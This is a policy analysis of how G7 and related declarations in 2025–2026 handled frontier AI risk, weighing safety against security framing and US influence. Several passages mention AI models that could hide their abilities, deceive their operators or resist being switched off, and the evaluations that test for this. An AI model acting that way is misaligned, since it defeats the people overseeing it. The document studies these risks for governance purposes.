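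In an annex, 20 governments, companies and other bodies describe what they will contribute. Only SaferAI, a European non-profit, proposed a project specifically about severe danger from frontier models, a workshop on estimating "large-scale risks to society". Singapore offered a session on the risks of AI agents and a workshop on chatbot safety. Anthropic pointed to its safety policy and model evaluations, which it was already publishing. Most of the others offered training or advice on using AI. One business association contributed its "Global Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda", and a productivity organisation offered podcasts and student internships.

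The Friends Group kept the G7's old vocabulary. Its members repeatedly use the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in the plan's opening paragraphs, nine months after the G7 leaders had abandoned it. This was probably Japan's doing, and it suggests that the governments outside the G7 did not object to the word "safe" and that Japanese officials were still attached to it.

### Leaders or officials?

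Heads of government have to do very little to keep the scheme going. OECD staff collect and publish the reports, Japanese officials recruit new countries, and the companies do most of the writing. As participation grew, the leaders went from backing the pilot in 2024 to offering only publicity in 2025.

Attendance at the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo is a further sign of which governments cared about the process. Ministers from nine countries came, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), and Japan was the only G7 member among them. A state minister read out a message from Japan's prime minister, published as *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Takaichi, 2026). It introduced AI as "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy", though Takaichi also called for a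 safe, secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem.

Leaders set up the process in 2023 and would not normally be expected to renew it at every summit. But the scheme needs more than routine upkeep. Its weaknesses are well known, and the remedies are mostly beyond the officials who run it. Governments could make reporting compulsory, pay for independent checks, or favour companies with good reports when they buy AI systems, as Bogen and colleagues suggested. They also thought that developers would benefit from knowing whether policymakers used the answers at all. Steps like these usually need a minister's or a leader's backing. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers commended the revised framework and wanted more organisations to join, but they took none of these steps.

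The reporting scheme's survival is good evidence that officials, the OECD and some ministers still paid attention to the Hiroshima work, but poor evidence that leaders did. It is also only partial evidence of attention to frontier safety, because so many of the new participants use AI or make specialised products.

The scheme may not have made the leading developers much more open, either. OpenAI and Anthropic based their answers on policies they had already written for their own reasons, and legal requirements may now be leading them to disclose more. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and EU requirements. It explicitly covers loss of control, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The OECD's 39 questions never required OpenAI to address loss of control.

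The history of climate reporting offers some hope for voluntary AI reporting. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies disclosed their emissions inconsistently until an international task force recommended a common format in 2017, which regulators later used as the basis for compulsory standards. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The Hiroshima framework could develop in the same way, but the British cut followed a legal requirement, and the G7 has not proposed one for AI.

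The framework has already been useful in a more modest way. When the digital ministers met in October 2026 to discuss the dangers of frontier models, the French chair's statement included it among the existing work that members could draw on, as 春夏冬 reports. If officials had let the framework lapse in 2025, the ministers would have had to start again with a new questionnaire and persuade Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to answer it.

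## How did frontier AI risk return to G7 texts in 2026?

Under France's presidency, the G7 returned to the dangers of frontier AI four times between May and November 2026. On 29 May the digital ministers named cyberattacks and some kinds of weapons that AI could make easier. On 17 June the leaders asked finance officials and cyber experts to look into frontier models. On 20 October the French chair of an online ministers' meeting issued the only one of the four texts to name loss of control, and the only one that the other members did not have to agree to. On 10 November the foreign ministers gave frontier models their own heading.

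### The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May

In their Paris declaration, the G7 digital and technology ministers put secure AI first among four priorities, ahead of adoption, energy use and children's safety online. Less than six months earlier, in Montréal, they had titled their passage on AI "Artificial Intelligence for Growth".

Under the new heading, "Promoting Secure AI", the ministers recognised that AI may carry risks from "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities". They also recognised that malicious people may misuse it for cyberattacks and for developing "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". The G7 had not named AI-assisted weapons in its main AI texts of 2024 and 2025.

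The texts did change, but only slightly. The declaration has two sentences on danger, about 50 words in all, and the next part, on adoption, runs to over 500. Even the part on secure AI includes material on cancer detection, African start-ups and government procurement. The ministers promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks and asked nothing of developers.

They also left out several dangers listed in the 2023 Code of Conduct, including nuclear weapons, self-replicating models and the ability to control physical systems. They did not explain why they omitted nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that the hardest part of building one is getting the nuclear material, and a chatbot can't help much with that.

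The ministers came closest to mentioning unintended behaviour with the phrase "design flaws". The term could cover anything from a biased loan-scoring program to a model that resists correction. It also implies that somebody designed the faulty part, whereas people who worry about loss of control worry largely about behaviour that a model picks up in training without anyone designing it. Readers who already had that worry could read it into the phrase, but others would not think of it.

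Agentic AI was the subject most relevant to loss of control, because a system that carries out tasks on its own has more opportunity to do something its users didn't want. The French presidency had commissioned a policy paper on it from Inria, France's national institute for research in digital science. The ministers noted the paper, but in their passage on energy and natural resources, next to a survey of how companies measure their models' electricity use.

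The ministers treated open models in a similar way. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, so a government worried about biological misuse has an obvious reason to ask which models developers should release openly. The ministers did mention "the management of possible risks" from openness, but their stated reason was that unclear terms could "undermine trust and weaken AI adoption". They did not connect open models with the misuse they had described a few paragraphs earlier.

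The declaration's most useful promise was to start discussions on comparing the methods different frameworks use to assess AI risk. The ministers wanted to include the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which public bodies that test advanced models work together. If governments and companies assess risk in comparable ways, a regulator in one country can use tests done in another. The ministers set no deadline, and they also wanted the discussions to promote innovation and adoption.

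### What governments called it at home

The UK government's web page introducing the text, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists the declaration's subjects as "AI safety", adoption, digital resilience and children's online safety. Yet the ministers never used "safe" or "safety" about AI systems. They used those words only in connection with children, much as the leaders had done in May 2023.

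The UK government's press release *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) uses the language of both safety and security. Its full headline includes "safe AI growth", and the summary below it refers to "secure" systems and to guarding against misuse.

As with the Kananaskis statement, Japanese readers would have noticed no change. In Japan's translation of the G7 declaration, the first priority is to ensure the safety ("安全性") of AI. British and Japanese officials may have considered the two English words interchangeable. They may also have wanted to show that the safety work they led in 2023 was continuing.

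Few people outside government would have learned that the G7 was writing about weapons again. The British headline was mainly about children, and CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) judged the outcome of months of negotiations by what ministers had agreed on minors and electricity.

### The American order on Anthropic's models

In June the United States gave its allies a more pressing reason to discuss frontier models. President Trump told the American developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its technology, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The order covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

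An access ban of this kind is a narrow security measure. It makes it harder for hostile foreigners to use a powerful model, but it also shuts out allies. It does nothing to stop Americans from misusing the model or to prevent the model from causing harm that no user intended.

For the other six members, the order turned a general worry about depending on American technology into a practical problem, because their companies and public services could lose a tool overnight. The order also hurt safety, at least if Washington applied the ban to officials, because a government cannot test a model its staff cannot use.

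### The AI executives at Evian

The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and spent most of the last day on AI. According to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), the Europeans wanted to limit American dominance of the technology.

London Mercury's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* links the session with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Every G7 member had at least one company on the list. The organisers seem to have chosen companies more by nationality than by capability, since Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs makes image generators. An organiser mainly interested in severe risk would have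 had little reason to choose either.

Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, summarised the big developers' message at the talks as a call for global rules on frontier AI, but added that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. The order to Anthropic supports Li's point, because a single government had just decided who in the world could use two frontier models.

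To address the access problem, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let countries other than the United States use advanced American models from firms such as Anthropic, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme could have helped with safety. Washington might have asked partners to guard the models against theft, or partners might have asked to test them before release. But the reports describe it as a way to restore access, and "trusted" refers to the country using the model, so a trusted partner could still be using an untrustworthy model.

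### What the leaders agreed on 17 June

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the summit text that deals with frontier AI, does not include the trusted partners scheme. Its AI passage is three sentences long, a little over 100 words. It comes after passages on oil reserves, exchange rates and the international financial institutions, and shares a paragraph with quantum technologies.

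The leaders cited "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models" as their reason for acting. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, "including in the financial sector", with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, while considering productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the other G7 groups.

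This was progress compared with Kananaskis. In 2025 the leaders had mentioned large language models only as something governments might invest in, and they had given nobody a task on frontier risk. In 2026 they treated the models' growing abilities as a reason for officials to meet. They also used the term "frontier", whereas the G7 had preferred "advanced AI" in 2023 and its digital ministers still did in May 2026. The leaders' statement needed everyone's consent, so President Trump accepted this language too.

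The leaders' request still falls short of a safety policy. It named no particular danger, so a finance minister could fulfil it by discussing whether chatbots will replace bank staff. The leaders also chose bodies responsible for finance and networks. The Cyber Expert Group brings together cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities to protect the financial system. Its members are well placed to assess what would happen if criminals used a frontier model to break into a payment network, but nobody would expect them to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities from its developer.

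The June 2026 request was not entirely new to the experts. In October 2025, in a statement summarised by HM Treasury (2025), the Cyber Expert Group had encouraged governments to monitor generative and agentic AI and deal with the cyber risks it might bring. The leaders had written almost nothing on the subject at Kananaskis four months earlier. Their 2026 request therefore added their backing to work that specialists had already started.

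Some people had expected more from Evian. The pre-summit book *G7 France* forecast that the summit would focus on "improving AI safety" and on strong international governance of AI and quantum technology. The company heads had asked for global rules, but the leaders' statement contains none for developers. It mentions technology companies only as participants in the finance ministers' discussions.

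### How officials followed up

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis to find out who would do what. Katayama tied the plan to the growing digitisation of financial services and the links between them, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), so the scenarios will probably involve trouble spreading from one bank to another. The officials set no date.

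An exercise is more useful than another round of discussion because participants may discover, for example, that no one knows whom to call at an AI company. It is also useful whatever the cause of the crisis, since a failed payment system needs the same repairs after an accident as after an attack.

Cyber officials had meanwhile described the problem in more detail in a June paper published by Cybersec Italia (2026). The paper is apparently the work of the G7 Cyber Working Group, which brings together national cybersecurity agencies. It covers AI and post-quantum cryptography, two of the subjects that the digital ministers said the group was studying that year. The paper is meant to build a shared understanding of cyber risks "from and to" advanced AI. Risks from AI arise when attackers use large language models as weapons, and risks to AI arise when they tamper with a model, compromise the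 software it depends on or steal data from it.

The drafters suggested that governments could reduce these risks partly with a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of the components that go into a system. The G7 already had a list of the minimum contents for such an inventory, which helps a buyer find out whether a system contains a component known to be unsafe. But both halves of the definition involve an attacker, so it doesn't cover a model that misbehaves without one.

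### Canada's proposal for a new organisation

On 22 September, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The proposal became known as a "technology stability board".

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for risks. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created its predecessor in 1999, and the larger G20 turned that body into the present board after the 2008 crisis. The board agrees standards that its members apply through their own laws, but it cannot force them to do so. An AI version would suit the G7, which has no secretariat to carry work over when the presidency changes. One obvious difficulty is that bank supervisors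 have long had powers to inspect banks and their books, while most governments have no such powers over AI developers.

Solomon's proposal is also a sign of how much the mood had changed. He was one of the hosts in Montréal in December 2025, when the ministers dealt mainly with helping small firms adopt AI and did not mention severe risk. Nine months later he proposed an international body for AI "safety", a word the G7 had stopped using in its agreed descriptions of AI under his own government's presidency.

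The other members did not publicly take up the proposal. When the digital ministers met four weeks later, they discussed using the institutions they already had.

### The French chair's statement of 20 October

The ministers met online on 20 October to discuss "AI security" and the protection of young people. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the second subject. The G7 members, including the United States, discussed AI with only the OECD present. France then issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models, which Japan's communications ministry published in a provisional Japanese translation. 春夏冬 describes that version in detail.

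France sorted the risks into two groups. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second covers malicious use of models to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

Much of this follows the May declaration closely. France repeated the opening about "transformative" opportunities in productivity, public services, science and health, and kept the same list of weapons, again without nuclear ones. The important change is in the first group of risks, where France replaced the ministers' "design flaws" with unintended behaviour and loss of control. G7 leaders and ministers had not named loss of control in any of their main AI texts since 2023, including the Code of Conduct, so France went further on this point than the G7 had at the height of its interest in safety.

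The French drafters also returned to what developers should do before releasing a model. The ministers and their representatives discussed measures providers could take at every stage to identify, assess and reduce risks, including before a product goes on the market and before and during deployment. The statement does not seem to have required testing, although that is the obvious way to identify a risk before release. "Provider" and "placing on the market" are standard terms in the European Union's AI law. France may have borrowed them, or they may reflect the EU's part in the meeting.

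According to the statement, the members needed a coordinated approach to understanding frontier models' risks and incidents and to sharing information about them. France wanted them to draw on existing work, and listed the international network of testing bodies, standards organisations such as ISO and ETSI, an OECD working party on AI governance, and the Hiroshima Reporting Framework. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

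### An optional high-level group

France also raised the possibility of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier models, particularly in a serious, fast-moving incident that affected several fields at once. A footnote listing the four existing channels shows the need for one. The digital ministers have a working group, national cybersecurity agencies have another, the Cyber Expert Group reports to finance ministries, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to the foreign ministries. An incident in which a frontier model helped criminals attack banks in several countries would concern all four.

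Three of those four channels are cyber groups, and only the digital working group has a remit that would naturally cover a model that goes wrong by itself. A high-level group made up mostly of cyber officials would probably respond well to an attack but might not recognise the early signs of an accident. France did not settle the group's composition.

France also did not settle whether the group would exist. In a literal translation from the Japanese, the members "were able to consider" several ways to coordinate better, including the group. It is a more modest idea than Solomon's organisation, since it would add a layer to the G7 and exclude other countries.

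春夏冬 points out that Japan benefits from this preference for existing institutions. Governments would have to compete over the rules and leadership of a new body, whereas Japan already runs much of the Hiroshima process. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, argued at the meeting that the process should respond quickly to new risks. He offered help with risk assessment and information sharing, and repeated the old formula of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

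### How much weight the chair's statement carries

The statement shows that the French presidency considered loss of control a proper subject for the G7, but not that the United States or anyone else agreed. The drafters were careful not to imply agreement. For example, they wrote that it was the French presidency that recognised the opportunities and risks of frontier models as inherently global, a phrase that also appears in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a separate text dated 10 November. Most of the other verbs record that ministers discussed or considered something. Under the Toronto researchers' rules, the statement would contain few commitments, if any.

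On a more generous reading, the discussion of loss of control that France reported probably did take place, because hosts don't usually embarrass their guests. American representatives took part, and the other governments probably found the wording tolerable. But a government can easily tolerate a phrase in somebody else's summary, because its officials don't have to defend it at home and no one can quote it back to them as a promise.

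It is unclear why loss of control is missing from the agreed text of May but appears in the chair's text of October. A member may have blocked it in May, or the subject may have become more urgent over the summer. If it became more urgent, a joint declaration in October might have included it. The agreed text that came three weeks after the chair's text is some evidence that a member blocked it.

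### The foreign ministers in November

The foreign ministers of all seven members and the EU's foreign policy chief met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Their joint text, the UK Foreign Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), begins with Ukraine and the Middle East. It covers 17 subjects, of which eight are countries or regions and nine are general problems. Frontier models are one of the nine and have their own heading, between the protection of satellites and economic security, according to 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言 中国の対ロ支援を非難、台湾東方の活動に懸念 拉致の即時解決も要求* (2026).

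The foreign ministers acknowledged the scientific and economic opportunities but warned that malicious users, both states and others, could exploit frontier models for cyberattacks and crime, and to acquire or improve chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. This is the fullest list of weapons in any G7 text that year, restoring nuclear weapons and adding explosives. The ministers also included hostile governments, which the digital ministers had not mentioned separately in May. They planned to continue their discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels.

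In 日本時事新聞's account, they did not mention unintended behaviour or loss of control. The Turkish news site Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) likewise described the declaration as warning about cyberattacks and crime and calling for stronger security in AI governance.

The omission of loss of control is weaker evidence than it looks. Foreign ministers deal with hostile states, and in the same declaration they condemned China's supply of weapons to Russia and expressed concern about North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency. They would probably focus on hostile uses of AI even if every member were worried about loss of control. Still, France was in the chair and the ministers had a recent French text to copy from, yet they kept only the half about malicious people.

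### The six checks on the 2026 texts

The table applies the same questions as for earlier years. It covers only the passages on AI in the leaders' and foreign ministers' texts.

| Did the drafters... | Digital ministers, May | Leaders, June | Chair's statement, October | Foreign ministers, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name CBRN or cyber misuse? | Yes, except nuclear | No: a task for cyber experts, but no named danger | Yes, except nuclear | Yes, plus explosives |
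| name loss of control or unintended behaviour? | Barely: "design flaws" | No | Yes, both | No |
| ask for testing before release? | No | No | Barely: ministers discussed measures before release | No |
| ask for risk or incident reporting? | Yes: the Reporting Framework, voluntary | Partly: cyber experts should share information | Yes: sharing information on risks and incidents | No |
| give a body a task on frontier risk? | Yes, barely: talks on comparing risk assessments | Yes: finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts | No: the high-level group is only an option | No: existing talks continue |
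| give more space to adoption, energy and growth than to risk? | Yes | No | No | No |

The 2026 texts are clearly better than those of 2025, which scarcely mentioned misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, but their treatment of the risks is scattered. The leaders assigned tasks without naming a danger. The French chair did name the gravest danger, but asked nobody to act on it. No 2026 text lists specific dangers and tells developers to test for them before release, as the Code did in 2023.

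The last row needs some caution. The leaders' passage passes partly because it is so short, and it is part of a statement about economic growth. The foreign ministers had no reason to discuss small firms' use of AI. The May declaration is the only one of the four texts whose drafters had to divide their space between adoption and risk, and they gave much more of it to adoption.

### Safety or security?

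Officials evidently used "security" broadly enough to include safety concerns, so the wording alone is weak evidence that security replaced safety. The digital ministers promoted "secure" AI in May and discussed "AI security" in October, and France put "security" in the title of its statement. But in May the ministers counted design flaws among the problems of secure AI, and in October France discussed loss of control, the hardest AI danger to describe as a security problem, under a security heading.

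The measures differ in how much they would help when a model causes harm without anyone attacking. The ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models would do nothing. Screening customers or sharing intelligence about hackers would do very little, because these accidents involve innocent customers and no hackers. Tests before release could help, and so could incident reports, provided that officials collect reports of accidents as well as attacks. Most of what the G7 agreed in 2026 is directed at hostile people. The chair's statement includes most of what would help with accidents, as a subject for discussion.

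Defenders of the security approach can fairly reply that the two kinds of work overlap more than this division suggests. A model that can break into a well-defended network is more dangerous both in a criminal's hands and if it acts against its operators' wishes, so an evaluator who measures that ability learns something about both risks. Strong computer security also makes it harder for a misbehaving model to spread. Governments that won't fund research on a hypothetical loss of control will often fund defence against hackers, so some safety work may survive best under a security budget.

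The overlap ends with dangers that come from a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Tests for misuse measure what a model can do when a person tells it to. Evaluators who want to know whether it will deceive its operators or resist being switched off have to examine what it does without being told to, and they may need to do so before the developer uses it internally. An official concerned only with hostile users has no reason to ask for this second kind of test. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had already run some of these tests on OpenAI's o1 model, so they were possible even though governments weren't asking for them.

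Judging by the three agreed texts, frontier AI returned to the G7 in 2026 as a security problem. Safety in the stricter sense returned in October, when France raised it and the others were willing to discuss it. Whether this leads to anything will depend partly on the next host, because a French chair's statement does not bind the American presidency that the digital ministers looked forward to in May for 2027.

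## Did US policy take safety out of the texts?

The US government changed its policy on AI in January 2025, and by June the G7 leaders had stopped using their usual phrase about "safe" AI. Any member can keep a phrase out of a joint text, so US policy is the obvious explanation. Kraus names the Trump administration's influence as the main reason democracies turned away from AI risk that year. There is fairly strong evidence that US policy changed the G7's wording, but much weaker evidence that it caused the neglect of safety itself, which other governments had begun to neglect independently.

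### What changed in Washington in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. The order was an instruction to federal agencies, not a law as Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* calls it, so the next president could cancel it with a signature. Three days later Trump signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. The G7 had used the three adjectives in the title of Biden's order since September 2023. An American official who accepted them in a new G7 text would have been repeating words from the title of an order the president had just revoked.

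Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he said, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for RUSI, a British defence think tank. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports his warning that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on US technology companies. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

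In early June, about two weeks before the Kananaskis summit, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus notes that its work now included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". At Kananaskis, the leaders dropped the Apulia promise to bring the members' AI institutes closer together. Renewing it would have been awkward when the American institute had just been given the job of resisting other countries' rules.

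The White House published its AI Action Plan in July, five weeks after the summit. The plan can't have influenced the Kananaskis statement, but it shows how officials were thinking. In a passage that names the G7 and other international bodies, they complained that "too many" efforts at AI governance had promoted "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas".

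Kraus writes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, which is probably what "cultural agendas" meant. The plan recommended deleting misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. All three subjects appear in the G7's Code of Conduct alongside biological weapons, so an official could read the Code as a safety document or a political one.

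The G7's work on AI safety also lost a supporter when the US government changed. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, has said that the Code was "built heavily upon" commitments that companies had made to the White House. Biden's officials also introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported. A subject can fade without anybody vetoing it when the government that supplied much of the material loses interest.

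Allies also had reason not to raise AI safety. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American firms. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with him may have hesitated to push AI policies he disliked.

### What American negotiators struck from drafts

The clearest report of an American demand over wording concerns the Paris summit, which wasn't a G7 meeting. According to RUSI, The Times reported that the United States insisted that the summit's statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Existential risk is the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future.

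France seems to have conceded only part of what the US wanted, as the organisers evidently kept the environment in the declaration. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* attributes the US refusal to sign to the declaration's heavy emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges.

The French organisers of the Paris summit played down existential risk, but probably not because the US demanded it. France had already turned a safety summit into an "action" summit about investment. By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Researchers presented their work on security threats in hotels around the city, and the organisers gave the new *International AI Safety Report* a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the organisers to respect what Bletchley had started and was disappointed,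 but these are simple facts about who spoke where.

Nothing comparable has come out about the G7 drafts. After Kananaskis, a Canadian official told reporters that American objections had killed a statement on Ukraine, but there is no sign that anyone complained to the press about a dispute over the word "safe". There may not have been one. Canada had chosen short statements so that all seven leaders could agree to them, and its officials had heard Vance's speech. If they left the word out to avoid an argument, there would be no deleted line for reporters to find. Without such evidence, the explanation that US policy caused the omission is hard to refute and cannot be confirmed.

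American negotiators left the references to the Hiroshima AI Process in the Kananaskis draft, which counts against a deliberate purge of AI safety. If they had been trying to remove it, they would have started with those references.

### Trump at Charlevoix in 2018

Trump's record shows that he has no fixed objection to G7 commitments on AI risk. At Charlevoix in 2018 he agreed to a set of AI commitments that, by Kirton's loose count, were mostly about risks. Kirton describes him as "fully on board" both then and at Kananaskis.

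"Fully on board" somewhat overstates US support in 2018. As Trump left the summit, he attacked his Canadian hosts on social media and announced that he had told US officials not to endorse the joint statement (Fortune, 2025). But he was angry with Canada about trade, and the leaders had issued their AI text separately from the joint statement.

Charlevoix is a poor test of the 2025 policy for a different reason. In 2018 the leaders were worried about bias, privacy and job losses. None of their promises implied that a government might examine an American model before its developer released it, and the phrase "AI safety" did not yet divide Republicans from Democrats. By 2025 the G7's safety work was associated with Biden and aimed at a few companies, most of them American. So Trump could easily accept the 2018 text and dislike the later one.

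### Why Britain is a misleading parallel

Britain also declined to sign the Paris declaration, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At first glance, a second government seems to have turned against safety at the same time, which would suggest a cause beyond US policy.

Britain wanted the declaration to say more about serious danger, whereas the United States objected to its social and multilateral language. A British spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

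The new name is harder to interpret. Kraus points out that the institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. British officials may have dropped these topics partly because they were the parts of the institute's work most likely to annoy the new US administration. They kept its work on the gravest risks. RUSI reports that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

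Britain therefore dropped the word "safety" and the most politically awkward part of the subject, but kept the rest. The G7 leaders at Kananaskis wrote nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrolled systems under any name. If they had kept these subjects, as Britain did, the change from "safe" to "secure" would hardly matter.

### Texts that didn't need American approval

American objections do not seem to have been the main obstacle in 2025, because frontier risk was also mostly missing from texts that the Trump administration did not have to approve. Biden's officials had accepted the 2024 G7 texts, which already contained almost nothing on dangerous capabilities. Some 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration without the United States, and Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the leaked text as containing "only the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims".

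Frontier safety was also absent from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, which the US government did not attend. The G20 includes all the G7 countries, so the other six could have raised frontier AI there without an American in the room. By Kirton's count, the leaders made 195 commitments, of which five were on AI, most of them unambitious and focused on Africa. The US can't be blamed for this omission, but it is weaker evidence than the absence of frontier safety from a European declaration, because South Africa was in the chair and China, India and Brazil have priorities of their own.

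Kraus makes the fullest case for blaming Washington, but he too concludes that the Trump administration "cannot singlehandedly explain" the change. He points out that France had begun planning its summit, and questioning a proposed European law on AI liability, well before the US election. Shamir and Khullar also treat the Kananaskis omission as part of a broader global shift.

Most likely, few G7 governments were pressing for language on frontier risk in 2025, so the United States had little to veto. But American policy probably explains why the leaders replaced the word "safe", which they could easily have kept in a text about adoption.

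### Washington's position in 2026

By 2026 other governments were pressing the issue. According to the G7 Research Group, the leaders were shocked by the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exposed weaknesses in the computer defences of governments and companies. Then, days before the Evian summit, the Trump administration, which had earlier called AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy", barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

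The ban was temporary, and the two attitudes are compatible. American officials object to rules for developers and to subjects they consider cultural, but not to treating a powerful model as dangerous in the wrong hands. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* compares the policy to American controls on advanced chips, under which Washington decides who receives the technology and on what terms. The 2025 Action Plan had recommended that the government test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. In November 2026 the G7 foreign ministers warned about the same threats, including explosives.

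In February 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that work confined to the most advanced models would threaten Vance's programme less than broad regulation would, and so had a better chance of American support. The record of 2026 supports his argument on misuse but not on loss of control.

| Text in 2026 | Did the United States agree to it? | Names misuse for weapons or cyberattacks? | Names loss of control? |
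|---|---|---|---|
| G7 digital ministers, May | Yes | Yes | No |
| G7 leaders, June | Yes | No | No |
| G20 ministers, September | Yes, as host | No | No |
| French chair's statement, October | Its agreement wasn't needed | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration, November | No | Yes | Yes |
| G7 foreign ministers, November | Yes | Yes | No |

The phrase "loss of control" appears in both texts that did not require US approval and in none of the four that did. The host's preferences can't explain this, because France presided over five of the six and was clearly willing to use the phrase.

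If anyone objected to the phrase, it was probably the United States, Germany, Italy or the EU, none of which signed the Paris Declaration. French President Macron had convened governments and AI companies on 9 November, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom among the nine countries that signed. Those four probably would not have blocked a phrase in the G7 that they were willing to sign elsewhere.

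Of these, only the United States has a declared policy that would explain an objection. But a missing signature does not prove hostility, since Germany and Italy are also missing and neither is known for opposing AI safety work. The list of signatories may also have been growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries the day after the meeting, not including Japan or the United Kingdom.

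Stanciuc also reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The US was therefore willing to talk about the subject, as it had been at the digital ministers' meeting in October. It may have objected to something other than loss of control. The signatories also committed to safety standards overseen by national authorities, which is close to what Vance had opposed in Paris.

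About a week later, the United States had its own declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes it as an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Japan and the United Kingdom were among the ten signatories, so both signed on to the French and American approaches within days. No other G7 country signed the American text.

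Access to American models may also make allies more careful about wording, since a government that hopes to become a "trusted partner" has a reason to avoid disputes over phrasing. Al Majalla argues that the ban gave Washington new leverage because Europe wants independence from American technology but can't yet do without it. On the last day at Evian, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the EU and the United States had to be strong partners on AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

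### The G20 ministers at Chapel Hill

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and hosted a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. The meeting shows what American officials propose when they are in charge. They opened by pressing the other members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that members unanimously supported the guidelines the Americans proposed, the Carolina Principles. China, Russia and all the G7 countries agreed.

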